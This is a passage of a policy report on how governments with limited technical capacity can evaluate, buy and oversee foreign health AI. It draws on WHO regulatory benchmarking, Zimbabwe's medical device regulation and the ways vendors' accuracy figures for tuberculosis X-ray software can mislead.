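# How governments without technical evaluation capacity can assess, buy and oversee health AI from foreign vendors

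## Why a health ministry often cannot check the AI it is offered

Health AI is software that uses machine learning to detect disease, advise clinicians or help run a health service. Foreign companies often offer it to governments in low- and middle-income countries (those below the World Bank's high-income threshold), but few of these governments have the staff, patient data or legal powers to find out whether a given product works. Medicines pose a similar problem. Countries with small drug agencies have coped for decades by relying on the judgement of stronger agencies and sharing work with their neighbours. Those arrangements are the obvious place to look for help with software, though only some of them carry over.

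In *Helping LMICs Buy, Build, and Stimulate Quality AI Products and Services*, the Center for Global Development (CGD), a Washington think tank, describes governments "inundated by AI pitches" and officials under pressure from their own leaders to keep up. Public procurement in low- and middle-income countries averages 13 percent of GDP, about $5.4 trillion a year, and CGD expects AI's small share of it to grow.

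Health ministries often have little capacity to assess the AI that vendors offer them. *Global Scan Shows AI's Promise for Health* (Vital Strategies, 2026) reviewed 83 countries and found that fewer than a third had national AI policies that explicitly address health. Specialists are also scarce. Tanzania has 60 radiologists for more than 58 million people, according to *A perspective on AI implementation in medical imaging in LMICs* (Marey, Ambrozaite and colleagues, 2025). This shortage makes software that interprets X-rays attractive, but it also leaves few people who can tell whether the software is accurate.

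### The parties and their three decisions

The vendor builds and sells the software. The health ministry buys it, or accepts it as a gift, for public clinics. The regulator, often separate from the ministry, is the national authority that decides which medicines and medical devices companies may sell. Regulators vary so much in strength between countries that the World Health Organization (WHO) grades national regulatory systems by "maturity level", from 1 to 4. A donor, such as a foundation or a foreign aid agency, may pay for the software. The clinic has to work with whatever is chosen, and usually has the least say in the choice.

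These parties face three decisions between them, which people in government often treat as one. The regulator decides whether a company may sell the product, based on whether the software is safe and performs as its maker claims. The ministry decides whether the country should buy it, and has to compare it with everything else the money could buy. No party is clearly responsible for deciding whether it still works a year later, because the clinic holds the patient records, the vendor controls the software, the ministry holds the contract, and the regulator may have the only legal power to order a withdrawal.

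Because of this confusion, a minister who hears from a salesperson that a European authority has approved a product may take that as a reason to buy it. A foreign approval can help a regulator through reliance, which means giving weight to another authority's assessment while still making its own decision. But the approval does not show whether district hospitals have working X-ray machines, or whether the laboratory can test everyone the software flags. Officials can also make the opposite mistake and treat a neighbouring country's purchase as proof that a product is safe.

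### What the software does, and the words for how well it does it

Software that looks for tuberculosis is the health AI that outside bodies have tested most for these countries. When a person with a long-standing cough has a chest X-ray, the software turns the image into a score. The clinic sends people who score above a set cut-off for a laboratory test of their sputum and sends the rest home.

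An AI medical device is software that uses machine learning and that its maker intends for diagnosis, treatment or another medical purpose. Its *intended use* is the maker's written statement of what the software does, which patients it is for, who should use it and where. If that statement covers only adults in hospitals, the software may be useless for children seen in a mobile van, and the maker has not claimed that it works for them.

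The cut-off is called the *threshold*. *Sensitivity* is the share of ill people the software flags, and *specificity* is the share of healthy people it clears. Lowering the threshold raises sensitivity but lowers specificity, so a vendor can truthfully report many different pairs of figures for one product and chooses which pair to put in its brochure. Either figure can be completely misleading on its own. PATH's *AI and Public Health* (2026), a digest of expert discussions that the global health organisation PATH held with the OECD, mentions generative AI models that had perfect sensitivity because they flagged every test case as positive. In practice, community health workers whose tools flagged everyone as high-risk were overwhelmed and had no clear next step.

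*Positive predictive value* is the share of flagged people who have the disease, and it falls as the disease gets rarer. If a ministry moves the tuberculosis software from a chest clinic to general health checks in a low-risk town, a larger share of its alarms will be false, even if sensitivity and specificity stay the same, because more of the people tested are healthy. *Drift* is a change in performance after installation caused by changes in patients, equipment or software.

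### What the vendor knows and the buyer does not

A vendor knows which hospitals and machines supplied the training images, which patients were missing from them, where earlier customers had trouble, and what the next update will change. The buyer typically sees a demonstration on cases the vendor picked, so the two sides have what economists call asymmetric information.

Even fairly well-equipped governments struggle to check the AI they buy. For *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI*, Johnson, Silva and colleagues (2024) interviewed 19 employees who work on technology buying or governance in seven American cities. Sales demonstrations shaped what officials believed about a product's benefits and harms, and vendors left out basic facts unless the city asked for them. Staff in cities without AI standards were often unsure what to ask. One team bought a chatbot without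 ever discussing wrong answers with the vendor. Ordinary software review covered matters such as security, usability and fit with existing systems, but reviewers assumed that the program did its job. Several cities had to sign before they could try the product at all. The sample is small, and it leans towards large cities, so the findings probably understate the difficulties of a health ministry with a handful of IT staff.

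*The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970), named after bad used cars, is the classic account of what happens next. Suppose cars range evenly in quality from 0 to 2, owners value a car at its quality, and buyers value it at one and a half times that. Every car should be sold, because buyers value each one more than its owner does. But buyers cannot see quality, so they will pay only what the average car on offer is worth to them. At a price of 1, only owners of cars worth less than 1 will sell. The average car on offer then has a quality of 0.5, which buyers value at 0.75, so they refuse. A lower price drives out the better of the remaining cars, and buyers refuse again for the same reason, until no cars are sold at all.

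A company that pays for careful trials of its health AI in African clinics cannot earn the money back if ministries have no way to tell its product from one that was not tested this way. This weakens the incentive to run such trials.

The analogy is loose in places. Akerlof's car owner learns the truth by driving, but a clinic that sends home a person with undetected tuberculosis may never hear of it, so a bad product can stay in service unnoticed for years. Akerlof's buyers also leave the market, which governments under political pressure do not reliably do. In the experiment reported in *When Life Gives You AI* (Erlei, Cau and colleagues, 2026), participants had ten rounds in which they could hand decisions, such as spotting fake hotel reviews, to an AI system chosen from a pool of ten. With no information on quality, they used AI too little when bad systems were rare and too much when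 bad systems were common, and they learned little from practice. Showing each system's accuracy improved their choices enough to offset a doubling in the number of bad systems, even though a second score, for how well the system would generalise, stayed hidden. The benefit shrank when bad systems dominated the pool. Volunteers judging hotel reviews differ greatly from a procurement committee, but the findings that people learned little about quality from use and chose better when shown a simple accuracy figure fit the ministry's situation well.

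Akerlof lists guarantees, brand names, chains, and licensing or certification as institutions that repair such markets. A guarantee moves the risk to the seller, but a ministry can enforce one for software only if the contract names a level of performance that the ministry can measure. A brand lets disappointed customers retaliate by buying elsewhere, but this is a weak threat from a ministry that has signed a ten-year contract in a market with few vendors. Certification is the regulator's job, and where the regulator cannot do it, the country has to rely on someone else's certificate.

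Testing by an independent third party follows from Akerlof's argument, though it is not on his list, because it supplies the missing information directly. Erlei and colleagues review evidence from other markets that outside verification and compulsory disclosure partly work. Restaurant hygiene grades improved kitchens and led customers to choose cleaner restaurants. Public report cards on healthcare providers also changed behaviour, but some providers responded by avoiding risky patients. A test that vendors can anticipate will attract the same kind of gaming.

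### How products arrive

Procurement rules are designed for open tenders, in which the ministry publishes what it needs, vendors compete, a committee scores the bids and lawyers negotiate a contract. At each stage, somebody can ask for evidence. But much AI comes in by other routes. Open Contracting Partnership's *The surprising shifts in how the public sector is buying AI* (2025), which draws on conversations with more than fifty practitioners and experts, lists free pilots, grants, academic partnerships and features built into tools that an agency already uses.

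When a donor grant pays for an AI product, the donor may also have chosen it. Sometimes the vendor is also a donor. In January 2026 the Gates Foundation and OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, committed $50 million in funding, technology and technical support to bring AI to 1,000 African primary care clinics and their communities by 2028, beginning in Rwanda. OpenAI's *Horizon 1000* (2026) promises to learn openly and to judge success by what improves care, but it does not specify who will judge.

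Bundling ties the software to something else the country needs. In September 2026, M42, a health technology company from Abu Dhabi, signed a ten-year partnership with Botswana's health ministry. According to *M42 Enters Africa With 10-Year Health Systems Partnership* (2026), the partnership covers digital health, a national genomics programme, precision medicine, and work on the supply of medicines and medical equipment. Such a broad arrangement may solve real problems, but it also makes any one part harder to refuse, because a ministry that rejects a weak algorithm is then in dispute with the company that helps supply its hospitals. An X-ray machine that comes with interpretation software already installed is a smaller example of bundling.

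Companies also approach government leaders directly. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has a three-year memorandum of understanding with the government of Rwanda that covers health, education and public sector software, and includes training and free usage credits for government developers. Agreements like this can serve a country well, but there is a danger when ministers announce the partnership first, because technical staff who then find a fault have to report a problem with something their superiors have already praised in public.

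### Why a free pilot can get past every check

A free pilot can bypass all three decisions. Where the regulator's powers apply only to products that are sold, a free one may fall outside them. The purchase decision doesn't take place either, because spending rules commonly apply only above a minimum price. A procurement director told Johnson and colleagues that such thresholds exist to "triage risk" by dollar value. This works badly for software, because a free product can do as much harm as an expensive one. In several of the seven cities, staff could take up free or cheap AI on the vendor's standard terms without telling anyone. Palantir, a data analysis company, gave New Orleans its predictive policing software as a philanthropic gift. Without a negotiated contract, the vendor has no duty to report faults or changes, so the ministry has nobody to tell it whether the software still works.

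The free pilot then tends to become permanent. By the time the vendor starts charging, staff have learned the system and records are in the vendor's format. Open Contracting Partnership's *Best practices in AI procurement* (2026) suggests that anyone offered a free pilot should ask at the outset, "What is your usual fee structure?"

Checking becomes harder as the number of projects grows. By 2012 Uganda had so many mobile health projects that the government ordered a nationwide halt while it drew up technical standards and aligned the projects with its national health strategy. *E-Learning for Medical Education in Sub-Saharan Africa and Low-Resource Settings* recounts this episode under the heading "pilotitis". According to PATH, most health AI initiatives in the 2020s are similarly fragmented, pilot-based and driven by donors.

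A ministry can still try a product before buying it. The Open Contracting Partnership recommends requiring a paid pilot. One city in the Johnson study required a contract and a written scope of work even for donations, and put them through the same central review as purchases.

### Why the place of use matters more for software than for a drug

An antibiotic tablet contains the same molecule in Geneva and in Lilongwe, and acts on the same bacterium in bodies that work in much the same way. Heat spoils some drugs, resistance differs between regions, and genes alter how some people break a medicine down. But a laboratory anywhere can check the tablet's contents, and the chemistry is good reason to expect a trial result from one country to hold roughly in another.

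A machine-learning model offers much less of that assurance. It learns statistical patterns from a particular set of past cases, and its accuracy depends on how closely new cases resemble them. Marey and colleagues cite a 2023 study in which a model's sensitivity dropped by up to 33 percent in younger patients, probably because the training data contained too few of them. Many low-income countries have young populations, so this weakness could do much more harm there than in an ageing country. A model can also fail in a new hospital with similar patients if the equipment is different. Marey and colleagues point to research on chest X-rays suggesting that differences in how sites take their images explain much of the performance gap that studies had found between racial groups.

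Nobody has a good measure of how many AI models in low- and middle-income countries rely on unrepresentative data. *Navigating ethical, regulatory, and implementation barriers to AI in healthcare* (Shahid, Nisha and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 60 sources and reports that more than 60 percent do. The review did not appraise the quality of those sources, so the figure suggests that the problem is widespread but is not a reliable measurement.

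Test results for health AI can also go out of date faster than those for a drug. An accuracy figure applies to one version of the software, at one threshold, on the patients and machines of the original test. A vendor that runs the software on its own servers can replace the model in every clinic overnight, and a clinic can change the software's accuracy by buying a new X-ray machine or screening a different group of people. A batch of tablets that passed its laboratory test stays much the same until its expiry date, and a drug company that wants to change the tablet has to manufacture a new one.

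## Finding out what the regulator can do and which products it covers

Someone in the country has to be able to ask a vendor for evidence, refuse the product, and remove it from clinics if it goes wrong. For medical products, this is usually the regulator's job. Before a ministry assesses a vendor's claims, it should find out whether its regulator has these powers over this kind of product and staff who can use them. An agency that regulates medicines well may have almost no authority over software.

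### How WHO grades a regulator of medical devices

WHO assesses regulators with its Global Benchmarking Tool, a checklist that assessors complete by examining an agency's laws, procedures and records. A separate version covers medical devices, which include thermometers, pacemakers and most diagnostic software. WHO (2026) counts more than 260 indicators under eight functions, from passing the necessary laws to overseeing clinical trials.

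Assessors give each item on the checklist one of four marks. An agency gets 0 percent if it can show no work on the item, 25 percent if it has started, 75 percent if it does everything the item requires but began only recently, and 100 percent if it has done so consistently over time. Assessors then combine the marks into a percentage for each function.

Only items with the full mark count towards the maturity level, and each level requires a set share of them. Suppose an agency put all ten of a function's equally weighted items in place last year. The function scores 75 percent but can still have a very low maturity level, because none of its items counts towards a higher one.

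At level 1, some elements of a regulatory system exist. At level 2, the agency performs the essential functions only in part. At level 3, the system is stable, well-functioning and integrated, and other countries generally start to trust the agency's work. At level 4, the system is advanced and keeps improving.

### What the tool found in Zimbabwe

In *Medical Devises Regulation in Zimbabwe*, Chiku, Maruta and colleagues applied the device version to the Medicines Control Authority of Zimbabwe between June and August 2022 and rated every function at level 1.

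| Function | What the regulator does | Score, 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| National regulatory system | Maintains the laws and institutions that the other functions need | 79% |
| Registration and market authorisation | Checks a product before sale, then approves or refuses it | 44% |
| Vigilance | Collects and investigates reports of harm or malfunction | 27% |
| Market surveillance and control | Checks that imports and products already on sale still comply | 40% |
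| Licensing of establishments | Licenses makers, importers and distributors | 62% |
| Regulatory inspection | Audits those firms | 68% |
| Laboratory testing | Verifies the maker's performance claims independently | 88% |
| Clinical trials oversight | Authorises trials and stops them if necessary | 18% |

The 88 percent for laboratory testing covers only condoms and gloves, the two kinds of medical device the authority regulated. The laboratory had accreditation and a good record with both, but its equipment for testing condoms can't be used to test software that interprets X-rays.

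Most of the weak scores came from gaps in the law. The authority works under an Act that covers medicines and "allied substances", a term the Act does not define. Companies could sell any device except condoms and gloves without prior assessment, and the authority had no clear power to recall a bad one. Importers had no duty to report harm. The Act mentions clinical trials only for medicines, so the authority did not know which device trials were under way. A company could have tested an AI product on Zimbabwean patients, perhaps as one of the free pilots that ministries often receive, without telling the regulator.

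Chiku and colleagues also found no legal provision that let the authority rely on other laboratories' decisions. Small regulators usually make up for limited capacity through such reliance, but the law may have to be amended first. The authority had vacant posts, and its staff had the skills for the devices it already regulated but not for others. It did not publish its assessments or a list of the applications it had approved and rejected, so a hospital buyer could not look a product up.

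Other institutions had some of the capacity the regulator lacked. Zimbabwe's council for laboratory scientists and its national microbiology laboratory register diagnostic tests for priority diseases, and only registered tests can compete in national tenders. Chiku and colleagues did not benchmark either body. Neither the regulator nor these two bodies would have covered tuberculosis X-ray software, because the two bodies deal with tests on human samples, such as blood or sputum, and the software analyses chest images. But a ministry assessing its capacity should look beyond the regulator, since the country's best judges of an X-ray product may work in a teaching hospital or the tuberculosis programme.

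Chiku works in WHO's department for regulation and prequalification, but this was a research study, not an official WHO grading, and it covers one agency in one year. Its method is easy to shorten, and a ministry official could learn a great deal by asking the regulator a few questions. Does the device law mention software? Can the agency refuse an import, or order every clinic to stop using a product? May it lawfully rely on a foreign assessment? If a nurse reports a fault, who reads the report?

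### The same agency can have two very different grades

Zimbabwe's authority has since done well with medicines. WHO began to benchmark it in 2021 and confirmed level 3 in May 2024, according to The Herald's *Zim among six African countries to reach WHO Maturity Level 3*. Pembere reported in *WHO Team in Zimbabwe to Assess MCAZ for Top Global Regulatory Standard* that an 11-member WHO team then visited to assess it for level 4, the top grade. Manyasi (2026) writes in a newspaper opinion piece, *What China's biotechnology rise means for Zimbabwe*, that Zimbabwe reached level 4 in July 2026, the first African country to do so and the fourth in the world.

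Progress on devices has been much slower. *Regulation of Medical Devices in Zimbabwe* (Rukwata, 2025), which the authority's director general presented to foreign device regulators in Tokyo in March 2025, still listed only condoms and gloves as regulated devices. Rukwata described monitoring after sale as limited. The authority had no structured way to handle the corrections that makers issue for devices already in use, and no complete database of the diagnostic tests on the market. The cabinet has approved principles for amending the Act, according to NewsDay's *MCAZ sets sight on WHO highest regulatory ranking*.

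*Regulatory Spotlight*, from the consultancy Sathguru, praises Zimbabwe as a "credible regulatory leader in medicines and medical products", and a buyer could easily misread "medical products" as including diagnostic software. A vendor could leave the same impression in a sales meeting by accurately quoting the level 4 grade.

Other countries' grades also cover only specific products. In August 2026, Mozambique became the tenth African country to reach level 3, for medicines and imported vaccines (allAfrica, *Mozambique Achieves Who Ml3 for 'Having Well-Functioning Regulatory System'*, 2026). South Africa's level 3, which WHO reconfirmed the same month, is for vaccines (SAHPRA, *South Africa Maintains WHO Maturity Level 3 (ML3) for Vaccine Regulation*, 2026). Anyone told that an agency is at level 3 should check which products the grade covers, starting with WHO's *List of National Regulatory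 Authorities (NRAs) operating at maturity level 3 (ML3)* (2026), last updated on 24 August 2026.

### Device regulation in Africa in 2025 and 2026

Regulation of medical devices has lagged behind that of medicines almost everywhere. In 2014, the World Health Assembly named device regulation among the least developed areas, according to WHO's policy on listed authorities. Chiku and colleagues cite a survey of southern African regulators in which just over half had a legal framework for devices, and fewer than half had one for diagnostic tests or imaging equipment. Basic information is also incomplete. The WHO Regional Office for Africa's *Regional Factsheet on Medical device regulation* reports that 40 agencies replied to WHO's 2020 and 2023 surveys of African regulators about devices, but nine countries, including Algeria, Angola and Zimbabwe, did not.

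Capacity to review AI was even more limited. Mateen, Aryeetey and Darko (2025), in *Do we need prequalification of AI as a medical device*, found only one regulator in sub-Saharan Africa, Ghana's, that systematically reviewed AI medical devices. No national authority in the region had reached level 3 for devices. At least one of them works for Ghana's regulator, so they may know less about other agencies. Their count also leaves out regulators that review an AI product only occasionally, when someone submits one. But even if they missed a country or two, most governments in the region had no domestic agency that could routinely review AI products.

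High grades for devices are new everywhere. Singapore became the first country to reach level 4 for devices in March 2026, after a WHO-led assessment by international experts in February. It already had level 4 for medicines. A poorer country looking for an agency to rely on has a somewhat wider choice, because WHO published a transitional list of 12 recognised device authorities in July 2026. The list includes Brazil's authority, according to Anvisa's *The World Health Organization publishes list containing regulatory authorities for medical devices* (2026).

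In August 2026, African health ministers adopted a strategy, running to 2035, to strengthen regulation of medicines, vaccines, diagnostics and devices (Channel Africa, *African Health Ministers adopt 10-year strategy to boost medical product regulation*). Vendors are offering AI contracts now, so ministries will have to make many of their decisions with the regulators they already have.

### Why monitoring after sale has to happen at home

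Zimbabwe scored lowest on trials, followed by vigilance at 27 percent and market control at 40 percent, both of which a regulator carries out after a product is on sale. A foreign regulator cannot do this work for another country. If a European or American agency has closely studied a vendor's technical file, much of its work is useful elsewhere because the file is the same, but reports of harm start in the clinic where the harm occurs.

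Suppose a nurse in Mutare, Zimbabwe, notices that the software keeps clearing people who are later found to have tuberculosis. Her report is useful only if somebody in Zimbabwe receives it, compares it with reports from other clinics, and can order all the clinics to stop using the product or change its threshold. The foreign agency has no power over Zimbabwean clinics. Its incident reports come from hospitals with different patients and often different X-ray machines, so it may never learn of a fault that appears only in Zimbabwe.

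Mateen and colleagues propose that a regulator should be able to rely on WHO's prequalification of an AI product only if the regulator meets a minimum standard for monitoring products after sale. WHO would set that standard in an annexe to the benchmarking tool. The condition is sound because a single assessment cannot catch a fault that appears later in use.

Setting a minimum standard for regulators is difficult. If WHO had required level 3 for devices, no regulator in sub-Saharan Africa would have qualified at the time of the article. Vendors could still supply clinics through pilots and donations that no regulator reviews, so a high standard could protect patients less than a low one. A more modest minimum would be a named officer who receives reports and a legal power to suspend a product. An agency at level 1 could meet that standard, and it would close the most dangerous gap.

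### Whether the product is a medical device, and how risky it is

A regulator's powers over medical devices apply to a product only if it counts as a device, which depends largely on the intended use the vendor writes for it. Software that flags signs of tuberculosis on a chest X-ray has a medical purpose and is a device in most countries that regulate devices. If a program only checks whether the X-ray is sharp enough to read, regulators in different countries may reasonably disagree about whether it is a device.

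Vendors have a reason to word the intended use statement modestly, because a riskier purpose brings closer scrutiny. Officials should compare the statement with the sales brochure and the ministry's own plans. If the brochure advertises diagnosis but the statement covers only "decision support", the regulator will assess the weaker claim while clinics act on the stronger one.

International guidance places medical devices of every kind into four classes, from A for the lowest risk to D for the highest, and regulators demand more evidence for higher classes. The International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), a group of national regulators that align their rules, has a more specific scheme for software that has a medical purpose of its own and is not part of a hardware device. A regulator places the software in one of four categories, with IV the riskiest, based on how serious the patient's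 condition is and how much the clinical decision depends on the software's output.

| Patient's condition | Output treats or diagnoses | Output drives the next clinical step | Output informs the clinician |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | IV | III | II |
| Serious | III | II | I |
| Not serious | II | I | I |

Tuberculosis software normally drives the next step in care, because its score determines who gets a sputum test. It therefore belongs in category II if the regulator considers the disease serious, or category III if critical. Either view is defensible, because tuberculosis usually develops slowly and responds to drugs but kills many people who go untreated.

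The category can also depend on where the software is used. In a hospital where a radiologist looks at every image, the score may do little more than inform the diagnosis. In a district clinic that has run out of laboratory supplies, staff may start treatment on the score alone, so the software is in effect making the diagnosis. A foreign authority will have classed the product for the use its maker declared, probably with well-staffed hospitals in mind, so the same software can deserve a higher category in clinics that lack specialists or laboratory supplies.

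The IMDRF scheme leaves each country to decide what evidence to require for each category. A regulator with a few staff can still use the table to choose which products to examine first.

### Software that device law does not reach

A lot of health AI has no stated medical purpose. Software that fills empty appointment slots, for example, is an administrative tool. If a new version ranks patients by how ill they are, there is a good case for calling it a medical device, but the vendor may release the change as a routine update and nobody may think to ask whether the software's classification should change.

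Insurance scoring is harder for a device regulator to cover. Kenya's public health insurance scheme, which began operating in October 2024, covers many people in informal work who have no payslip. The scheme asks these households about things such as their housing, uses a formula to estimate their income from the answers, and sets their contribution based on that estimate. The formula doesn't assess anyone's health, so a device regulator has no grounds to examine it. Yet if it overestimates a poor family's income, the family may not be able to afford its contribution and may put off going to hospital. Such an error can do more damage than a fault in many low-risk devices. The scheme or the ministry could check the formula fairly cheaply by comparing its estimates with incomes measured directly in a household survey.

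General chatbots also fall outside the regulator's remit, because a company that sells an assistant for every purpose and disclaims medical advice in its terms has declared no medical use, even if nurses regularly ask the assistant about drug doses.

Someone has to decide whether a borderline product counts as a medical device. The *Medical Devices Including In Vitro Diagnostics (IVDs) Regulations, 2026* (2026), a draft from Botswana's medicines regulator, BoMRA, have a provision on borderline products alongside those on classification, registration and reliance. Even without such a provision, a ministry can ask its regulator for a written opinion, before it publishes a tender, on whether the product is a device and, if so, in which class. If the regulator says it is not, the ministry knows that no one else will check the product and that it has to arrange the checks itself.

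### South Africa: rules for firms before rules for products

In a notice to industry, the South African Health Products Regulatory Authority (SAHPRA, 2025) placed devices that use AI and machine learning under its existing oversight of medical devices. It also acknowledged that it had not begun to register individual devices, although regulations published in December 2016 require registration.

SAHPRA does regulate the companies. According to its *Medical Devices*, a firm that applies for a licence to make, distribute or wholesale devices must list all of its devices, appoint a representative who lives in South Africa and declare the state of its quality management system. When manufacturers and distributors renew their licences, they must show a certificate for ISO 13485, the international standard for quality management in the device industry.

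These controls are useful for AI because they give the authority a person in the country whom it can hold responsible, and a list that could help it trace who supplied a faulty product. But no regulator has examined the software. ISO 13485 covers how a company organises and documents its work, and a well-organised company can still sell a model that misses tuberculosis in people with HIV. A ministry should therefore be wary when a vendor says it is licensed by SAHPRA, since the licence applies to the firm and is no evidence that the software is accurate.

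SAHPRA is working on the missing part. Its *Medical Devices Registration Feasibility Study report* (March 2026) aimed to define a risk-based way of registering both imported and locally made devices.

### Basic controls first, expanded controls later

WHO recommends that countries build device regulation in stages. Its model framework, first issued in 2017, separates basic controls from expanded ones, so an agency with few staff does not have to do everything at once. The basic controls include risk classes, registers of firms and products, a law that defines a medical device, and a legal basis for relying on other regulators' decisions. They also include some control over imports and a way to receive safety reports and withdraw unsafe products. The expanded controls come later and include reviewing makers' technical evidence, auditing quality systems, overseeing clinical studies and testing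 devices in a laboratory.

This order suits AI reasonably well. Only a national government can exercise most of the basic powers, and the country can rely on other authorities' assessments until it has people to do the most technical work.

A customs officer can stop a crate of gloves at the border, but a clinic can start using software on a foreign server without anything arriving at a port. The regulator therefore has to control software through the register rather than through import controls. The government can tell public clinics to use only listed products, and the regulator can require each entry to name the version and a representative in the country.

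Zimbabwe has adopted the staged approach. In Rukwata's timetable, the authority would introduce basic controls in 2026, starting with devices and tests of particular public health interest. In 2027 and 2028 it would review those controls and prepare to expand them. Even on this schedule, the authority will probably not be reviewing device makers' evidence in depth before the end of the decade, and South Africa's experience suggests that such timetables slip. The authority will also have more familiar products to deal with. Mushonga and Muruva's *New regulations to improve quality of medical devices* gives syringes, needles, glucometers and pacemakers as examples in its report on the planned expansion. A ministry that wants X-ray software among the first devices under the new controls will have to ask for it.

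### Which functions to keep, share or borrow

A government can decide which of the eight functions to borrow, share or keep in the country according to what each one needs. Work on the vendor's technical file is the easiest to borrow because the file is much the same in every country. In September, WHO (2026) made more of this work available by extending prequalification to more devices, including tuberculosis screening technologies. Neighbouring countries can share work that costs a lot to set up but little to reuse, such as a collection of test cases. Work that involves legal force or knowledge of what is happening in the clinics has to stay in the country. The table also includes sorting products, which comes before all eight functions.

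| Task | Keep at home | Share with neighbours | Borrow from a stronger authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law and legal powers | Passing the law, including the power to suspend a product | Model wording | Nothing |
| Sorting the product | The ruling on whether it is a device, and its class | Rulings on similar products | The foreign class, as a starting point |
| Market authorisation | The decision, and a check that the intended use fits local clinics | Joint review of vendors' files | The technical assessment |
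| Licensing of firms | The importer's licence and a named local representative | Names of firms that have lost a licence | Nothing |
| Inspection | Visits to importers and local suppliers | Joint audits | Audits of the maker's quality system |
| Laboratory testing | A local test before purchase | A set of test cases kept from vendors | Results of independent tests |
| Clinical trials | Authorisation, ethics approval and the power to stop a trial | Scientific review of trial plans | Findings of trials abroad |
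| Vigilance | Receiving and investigating reports, then acting on them | Fault reports, with the software version | Foreign safety warnings, as an addition |
| Market control | Checking which version clinics run, and ordering withdrawals | News of withdrawals | Nothing |

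## Reading the vendor's evidence

A ministry official who has never trained a model can still judge much of a vendor's evidence, because many of its weaknesses concern ordinary matters, such as which patients the vendor tested the product on and who ran the study. The official needs the right documents and some practice in seeing how a correct figure can mislead.

### What to ask for

WHO's *Screening and Triage of TB Using Computer Aided Detection Software* (2024) is a draft list of what makers of tuberculosis X-ray software must submit for prequalification, WHO's assessment of products for international buyers. It has about fifty headings, many on software engineering or the company's quality system. WHO warns that its specifications are not designed for procurement. The list below keeps the items a non-specialist can check and broadens a few of them.

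| Ask the vendor for | What to look for |
|---|---|
| Intended use statement | The patients' ages, the setting, the user's training, and whether the software replaces a human reader or only assists one |
| Version history | The date of each version, what changed and why, and which studies tested it, ending with the version on offer |
| Market history | Every country that has approved the product, with the date and the local product name, and every regulator that has refused it |
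| Incidents and recalls | Faults and corrections by country and version, next to the number of copies sold |
| All test reports | Unpublished studies as well as published ones, who led each, the threshold, and the laboratory test that settled who was ill |
| Results by group and machine | Separate figures for older people, people with HIV, people who have had tuberculosis before, and each make of X-ray machine |
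| Known limitations | Unfixed bugs, patients on whom the software performs poorly, and what it does with a blurred image |
| Instructions and brochures | Any claim that the test reports do not support |

WHO recommends this software for digital chest X-rays of people aged 15 and over, so a vendor offering it for a school screening campaign needs separate evidence on children under 15. The draft asks only about similar or earlier products that the same regulator refused. A ministry should ask about refusals by any regulator, and about applications the company withdrew.

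Under the draft, a maker with no incidents to report must confirm this on company letterhead. Such a letter is weak evidence of safety if the product is used in only three clinics, or mostly in countries where nobody has a duty to report harm, so the sales figures should accompany it.

Separate results for each patient group matter because an average can hide a serious weakness. Suppose software detects 92 percent of tuberculosis cases in people without HIV and 70 percent in people with it. If one in eleven tuberculosis patients in the vendor's test had HIV, the software would detect 90 percent of cases overall. In a clinic where half the tuberculosis patients have HIV, it would detect 81 percent.

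Some vendors will object that these papers are confidential. The ministry can offer to sign a confidentiality agreement. A company that has been through a rigorous approval process should already have most of the papers.

### How a correct figure can mislead

Software can do well on a test because the test data are too similar to its training data. Suppose a vendor collects 10,000 X-rays from one hospital, trains the software on 8,000 of them picked at random and tests it on the rest. Some patients had several X-rays, so their images end up in both sets, and the software may recognise an old scar instead of learning what tuberculosis looks like. Even if no patient appears in both sets, it may pick up quirks of that hospital, such as the portable machine used for the sickest patients. It might then detect 96 percent of cases in the vendor's test but 80 percent in a hospital across the country.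 WHO wants test data that are separate from the training data and come from at least two of its world regions. An official can start checking this by comparing the names of the hospitals in the two sets.

The threshold is also much easier to choose once the results are known. A vendor with scores for 1,000 people, 100 of whom have tuberculosis, can try every threshold and find that 42 gives the most attractive figures. It flags 90 of the people with tuberculosis and clears 630 of the 900 without it, so the vendor advertises 90 percent sensitivity and 70 percent specificity. But a clinic has to set its threshold before it knows who is ill. If its older X-ray machine produces slightly lower scores, a threshold of 42 might catch only 75 of the next 100 patients with tuberculosis.

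The studies behind WHO's 2021 recommendation set their thresholds in this way, to reach 90 percent sensitivity. According to its summary of that evidence, WHO then compared the software's specificity at that threshold with that of human readers in the same studies. This is a reasonable way to compare them, but it doesn't predict how the software will perform in a clinic. WHO acknowledges in its draft that nobody knows what sensitivity a threshold fixed in advance would have produced, and its calculations allow for anything from 60 to 90 percent.

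When a vendor advertises that its software outperforms doctors, the official should find out which doctors. Two recent graduates looking at images on a laptop might find 60 of 100 cases, while an experienced radiologist would find 88. If the software finds 75, the vendor can truthfully claim a 25 percent improvement. In the screening evidence that WHO's draft cites, human readers correctly cleared between 14 and 63 percent of healthy people, so software that clears 40 percent would do much better than some of them and much worse than others. The draft calls for at least three radiologists in the comparison, with details of their training and experience. In a district with no radiologist, though, the more useful comparison is with the clinical officer who looks at the X-rays now.

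Sometimes the evidence is sound but applies to an earlier version of the product. Suppose a hospital published a good study of version 3, but the vendor now sells version 6, which it retrained to find broken ribs and lung cancer as well. Sensitivity for tuberculosis in thin patients has dropped from 88 to 79 percent, and nobody outside the company knows. Updates are frequent. WHO based its 2021 recommendation on three products, and by June 2025 all three had new versions, according to EATG's *WHO approves six software products for the computer-aided detection of TB* (2025). An old study is still somewhat useful, since many updates are improvements. The vendor can show that its new version is at least as good by running the old test images through it, as long as it has not since trained on those images.

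A vendor that pays for research can shape the evidence without falsifying anything. Suppose a company funds trials in five hospitals and the software does poorly in three. The company publishes only the other two trials, in journal articles with its employees among the authors. An official who reads both articles closely will find nothing wrong with either. In its draft, WHO therefore tells makers to report every relevant study and identify the ones they led. Most journal articles list the authors' employers and funding, and checking them takes a minute.

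The most common unsupported conclusion is that accurate software benefits patients. Suppose a nurse used to identify 60 of every 100 people with tuberculosis in a district, and the software identifies 90. The laboratory has supplies to test only half of those 90, and some of the people tested never return for their results. In the end 35 people start treatment, about as many as the year before, so the district is no healthier even though the vendor's figure is correct. Under WHO's draft, prequalification deliberately does not cover whether the software improves care. WHO assigns that question to health ministries and the managers of tuberculosis programmes.

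### How much evidence products on the market have

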